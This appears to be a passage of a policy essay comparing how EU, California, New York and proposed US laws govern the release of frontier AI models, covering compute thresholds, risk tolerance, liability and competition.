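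A duty to assess and publish is much less burdensome and need not delay the release. The developer would have to publish its test results on the virus answers, and could then release the model anyway. Publication may still change the developer's decision, because customers, journalists and courts can read the results.

Liability leaves the release decision entirely to the developer. After an outbreak, a victim's family would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model and that its answers made a difference. In an ordinary negligence case, they would also have to show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still need evidence of what the attacker asked.

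Insurance puts a price on the risk in advance. In the worked example, the virus model with safeguards had a 0.08% chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 80 expected deaths a year. If courts awarded £2 million per death, an insurer would need at least £160 million a year to cover this model, compared with £4 billion for the model without safeguards. That difference would give the developer a strong reason to install the safeguards. But one epidemic would produce £200 billion in claims, more than most insurers could pay. Many countries cap the liability of nuclear operators partly for this reason, which leaves the public to bear the rest of the risk.

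### What European law requires

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. The table compares them with a bill in the US Congress that would require approval.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Legal form | Can a regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Duty to assess | It has no advance veto, but can demand restriction or withdrawal |
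| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Duty to assess and publish | It has no veto |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Duty to assess and publish | It has no veto |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Prohibition, pause and approval | Yes |

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

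Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Signatories must give the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, a framework that explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The decision has four steps:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
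2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests or safeguards are worse than they seem.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again.

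For the virus model, the developer might accept the risk if fewer than 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the model's help. If 12% succeed, the developer can release the model. A developer with a 10% limit would have to hold back the same model, yet both could be following the Code. Both would have to justify their limits to the AI Office, but neither the Act nor the Code gives officials a number to compare them with. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them.

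The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could stop a release, but the Commission will usually have grounds to use them only after the model is on the market. That may be soon enough for a model on the company's own servers, but it is too late if the weights have been published.

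### What California and New York require

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and a report on each new model they release. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

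California's legislature therefore defined how severe an incident must be but let each company decide how probable an incident it will tolerate. A developer that considers a 1% yearly chance of such an incident tolerable can write that into its framework, which the law then requires it to follow. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. The fines also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

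New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

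Even under the original version, the developer would have judged first whether its own risk was unreasonable, without needing approval to release. But a court could later have disagreed, and it could have considered whether the release was safe enough, not only whether the company had kept its own promises.

### A proposed ban and an emergency order

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who broke the law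 could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

The two sponsors define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their summary doesn't specify whether that means an average person or the best experts, and whether the ban covers models already on sale could depend on the answer. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Casar has since called for a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

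The US government has already stopped a release without any such law. In June 2026, its export control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of the security concern. Before launch, the company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

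Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of a way around those safeguards, which exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that rival models such as GPT-5.5 had the same flaw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it wrote. Still, a developer can't prepare for an unpublished limit. The order let officials act as quickly as an emergency requires, but it stated no harm condition or knowledge condition, so nobody outside the government could check whether it was consistent with how officials treated other models.

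### Which models the rules cover

Most AI laws start with the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls training computation a useful proxy for what a model can do. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so they can find out early whether the law will apply. Tests of ability, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test, and people can dispute the results.

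A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

But a higher threshold would miss more of the capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with considerably fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

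According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not get a low figure by leaving them out. One reader replied that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26. A threshold at that level could therefore cover a company's best model and miss its next best, which may also be dangerous. If the virus model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 would not require its developer to publish a report on it, however good its answers about viruses were.

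Better algorithms will make this problem worse. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although Anthropic would lose little by it because it already publishes its safety policies.

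Existing laws allow some correction. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk if the model is capable enough. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Unlike computation,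 loss would reflect better pretraining algorithms, but it would still miss a dangerous ability that a model gained through reinforcement learning.

A law could also list the dangerous abilities, as the Sanders and Casar bill does. The bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models, because the bill's sponsors have said that today's AI can automate research. The magazine opposes the bill, but its reading is plausible. The evaluator METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A prosecutor and a company could disagree about whether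 that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

Because the computation triggers cover too little and the list of traits may cover too much, a regulator could use computation only to decide which models a developer must test, and use the test results to decide what the developer must do next. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. The computation threshold could then be low, because exceeding it would require a developer to run tests but would not by itself block the product's release.

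### Who should choose the tolerance

In Europe, California and New York, developers choose how much risk to tolerate, and officials check their reasoning or their honesty. The case for this arrangement is that developers know their models best and can change a limit as soon as they learn something new, but they also profit from setting loose limits.

AI companies rarely seek outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. The best score for seeking outside guidance was 10%, which Google DeepMind earned by referring to research and industry forums. Few companies had anyone on staff whose job was to object. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

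Khlaaf and West argue that neither AI companies nor AI safety organisations should set these limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts also make the decision.

The opposite worry is that legislators lack the competence to set the limit. They may not understand what a test can show, and could choose a limit that no developer can check. They are also slow, and might copy a risk limit from another industry without noticing that it covers one site or one hour of flight. An expert agency would make fewer of these mistakes. But if the agency also decided how much risk to accept, voters would have no obvious way to change that decision, and the agency's experts might come from the companies it regulates.

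Britain's limits on nuclear risk show how to combine expert judgment with public accountability. In 1987, the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidance on how much risk is tolerable. The agency published its figures in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. Experts drafted the numbers, but anyone could read and dispute them, and ministers answered to Parliament for the agency's work.

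For AI, a legislature could set the severity and the probability, for instance no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that any one model causes 1,000 deaths. A regulator would then translate the limit into tests and update them as models change, without a new vote each time. The developer would supply the evidence. If the best tests could not show that a model met the limit, the regulator would have to tell the legislature, which could either accept weaker evidence or accept that nobody may release such models yet.

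Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for the public to help set limits, for example through panels that include several affected groups. A citizens' panel has fewer commercial interests than a company. But voters don't choose its members and can't remove them, so it is better suited to advising the legislature than to replacing it. The advisory board in the Sanders and Casar bill would consist of AI experts, so the new department would need other advice on how much danger the public accepts.

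Democratic consent also has limits. A majority could vote for a risk that falls mainly on a minority, or on people in other countries. Elected governments may also set a loose limit because they want a model for their own armed forces. Publishing a numerical limit doesn't prevent either, but it lets the people at risk see what others have decided for them.

### Whether strict rules protect large companies

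Critics of approval often argue that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose approval costs $20 million per model. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each approval, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half of its revenue. The start-up might give up or sell itself to the larger company, which would then face less competition.

The main duties in California's and New York's AI laws apply only to large companies. This protects competition, but a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. As training gets more efficient, a small company becomes more likely to build a model that could help start an epidemic, which makes the exemption harder to defend.

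It would be better to exempt models that are clearly not dangerous and to make testing cheaper for the rest. A government could run the laboratory trials itself and charge companies in proportion to their revenue. Approval might even help some start-ups, because a hospital that has never heard of a company could rely on the regulator's judgement.

The other legal forms can favour large companies too. A start-up with $40 million in revenue couldn't pay the £160 million insurance premium for the virus model, and a large company can better afford to fight a lawsuit. If a small company can't afford to make a dangerous product safe, that is a reason to help it with the cost, not to let it release the product. Favouring large companies is a much stronger objection to rules that require paperwork that doesn't reduce the risk.

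### Whether development would move abroad

A company can't escape a rule about sale by moving. The EU AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But a company can withhold a model from that market, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans then lose the model's benefits but may still face its worst risks, because someone could use it elsewhere to start an epidemic that spreads to Europe.

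Rules about development are easier to avoid, because a company can train a model in one country and use it there without selling it anywhere else. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

Inspectors could enforce such agreements by watching large data centres, but efficient training makes this harder. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to complete 10^26 of them. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips, which are difficult to hide. Completing 10^25 operations in the same time would take about 2,900. The LessWrong post calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring computation, and suggests that smaller, unmonitored groups of chips may already be enough to train dangerous models.

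Khlaaf and West reject the argument that competition with China justifies looser limits. They point out that American engineers developed strict methods for nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that an adversary could exploit an unreliable AI system in a power grid or a weapon. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to hurry AI into military use. It is less convincing against the fear that a rival will build a much more powerful system first, since a country's AI could be very reliable and still less powerful than its rival's.

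The threat of relocation is therefore a weak objection to requiring approval before sale, but a serious objection to a ban on development in a single country. The strength of the threat also depends on what a company would give up by moving. Developers need chips, electricity, skilled staff and customers. A government that controls access to any of these can use its rules to influence companies abroad.
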